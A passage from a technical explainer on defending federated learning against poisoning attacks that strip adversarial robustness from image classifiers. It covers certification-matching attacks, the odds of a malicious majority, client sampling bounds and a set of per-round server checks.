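Zizzo and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows exactly which images the server will certify and tries to match the honest model's results on them. When the server checked only certified accuracy at the small MNIST perturbation budget, the attacker could pass the check and still leave the model vulnerable to larger perturbations.

Matching the certified loss at the full budget was much harder. The attack stalled at 500 images, finding no solution in 72 hours, while the server certified 1,000. Matching more images also made the model more robust in general, when the attack was meant to remove robustness. On CIFAR-10, the attack never produced a working model.

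This is encouraging, but it shows only that one attack failed on small networks. Zizzo and colleagues note that larger models might have enough capacity for both goals. Keeping the certification images secret and changing them regularly would make the attack even harder.

Certification can take a few seconds per image on complex data, so the server certified only 100 CIFAR-10 images. At three seconds each, that adds five minutes to a round, or about 42 hours over 500 rounds. The server also needs its own data, and for CIFAR-10 it set aside 5,100 training images, about a tenth of the dataset, for certification and the other tests.

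### The odds of a malicious majority

If a share $p$ of a large federation is malicious and the server picks five clients, the chance that at least three are malicious, enough to control the median, is

$$\Pr(X\ge 3)=\sum_{k=3}^{5}\binom{5}{k}p^k(1-p)^{5-k}.$$

For $p=0.35$, the three terms are 0.181, 0.049 and 0.005, which add up to about 23%, so Zizzo and colleagues' attackers would gain control about once every four rounds. For $p=0.01$, the chance is about one in 100,000.

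Picking more clients makes a malicious majority rarer. In *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, Allouah, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2024) prove that honest clients will outnumber malicious ones in all of $T$ rounds, with probability at least $q$, if the number picked per round is at least

$$\left\lceil\frac{\ln\big(4T/(1-q)\big)}{D}\right\rceil+2,\qquad D=-\tfrac12\ln\big(4p(1-p)\big).$$

The last column below applies this formula to 500 rounds with 99% certainty.

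| Malicious share | Majority in a given round of five | At least once in 500 rounds | Clients per round by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 200,000 | 7 |
| 1% | 1 in 100,000 | 0.5% | 10 |
| 10% | 0.9% | 99% | 26 |
| 20% | 5.8% | Nearly 100% | 57 |
| 35% | 23% | Nearly 100% | 261 |

The formula overestimates how many clients the server needs to pick per round. At 1%, five clients give more than 99% certainty, and at 10%, direct calculation gives 17 clients instead of the formula's 26. In Allouah and colleagues' experiment with 30 malicious clients out of 150, training failed when the server picked fewer than 30 per round, which is about half the number the formula requires.

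The odds of a malicious majority in a round depend mostly on the share of clients that are malicious, which the operator has to guess. Xiong and colleagues consider even 10% to 25% unrealistic for an app with billions of users, and Shejwalkar and colleagues put the limit at 0.1%. At 0.1%, the risk is negligible even with five clients per round. The risk could be serious in a small federation or one where anyone can register accounts.

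### Checks for each round

No later study seems to have tested newer defences against unhardening. The existing results still suggest a routine for the server to follow before it accepts a new global model:

1. Measure clean accuracy on held-out data, and investigate a sudden rise as well as a fall.
2. Run PGD with the full budget on about 1,000 held-out images.
3. Test the model on adversarial examples made on an earlier global model. If these fool it more often than PGD on its own gradients does, it is probably masking its gradients.
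4. Certify a small, changing set of images, and compare the certified accuracy and loss with those of a trusted earlier model.
5. If a check fails, discard the round and keep the last model that passed.

Running PGD on 1,000 images takes about 10,000 forward-backward passes. A client that has 1,000 images and perturbs half of them does about 6,000 per epoch, so the check takes less computation than one epoch of training on two such clients. Testing transferred examples takes even less, and in *FAT* a transfer attack cut the masked MNIST model's apparent robust accuracy from 81.99% to 12.64%. Certification takes the most computation, so an operator might run it only every few rounds and always before releasing a model.

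The choice of baseline matters for slow attacks. Zizzo and colleagues accept a round if each accuracy is at least 90% of the previous round's and the certified loss has changed by no more than 10%. They assume that attackers can't coordinate over several rounds. If they can, adversarial accuracy could fall from 0.427 to 0.052 in 20 rounds without ever breaking the 90% rule. Kim and colleagues' strongest gradual attacks, which ended near 0.01, would have broken it at some point, but those that ended near 0.12 needed an average fall of only about 6% per round. The server should therefore compare each model with the best earlier result. With a floor at 90% of 0.427, it would reject any model below 0.384. (Normal variation on 1,000 images is about 1.6 points, so false alarms should be fairly rare.)

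Clean held-out data isn't enough to detect this kind of poisoning. *GuardFed* (2025) describes several defences that use server-held data to judge clients' models or updates. Kritharakis, Jakovetic and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering*, designed one that needs only an honest server and one honest client. But an unhardened model has a low loss on clean images, so a server that scores models by their loss should also test them on perturbed images.

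Unlike the median and trimmed mean, testing the global model works with secure aggregation, but it can't show which client caused the damage.

An operator without suitable data could ask clients to run the PGD test on their own images and report the results. Malicious clients can lie, so the server should take the median of the reports. It should also ask far more clients than the five it picks for training, because malicious clients could more easily form a majority in a group that small.
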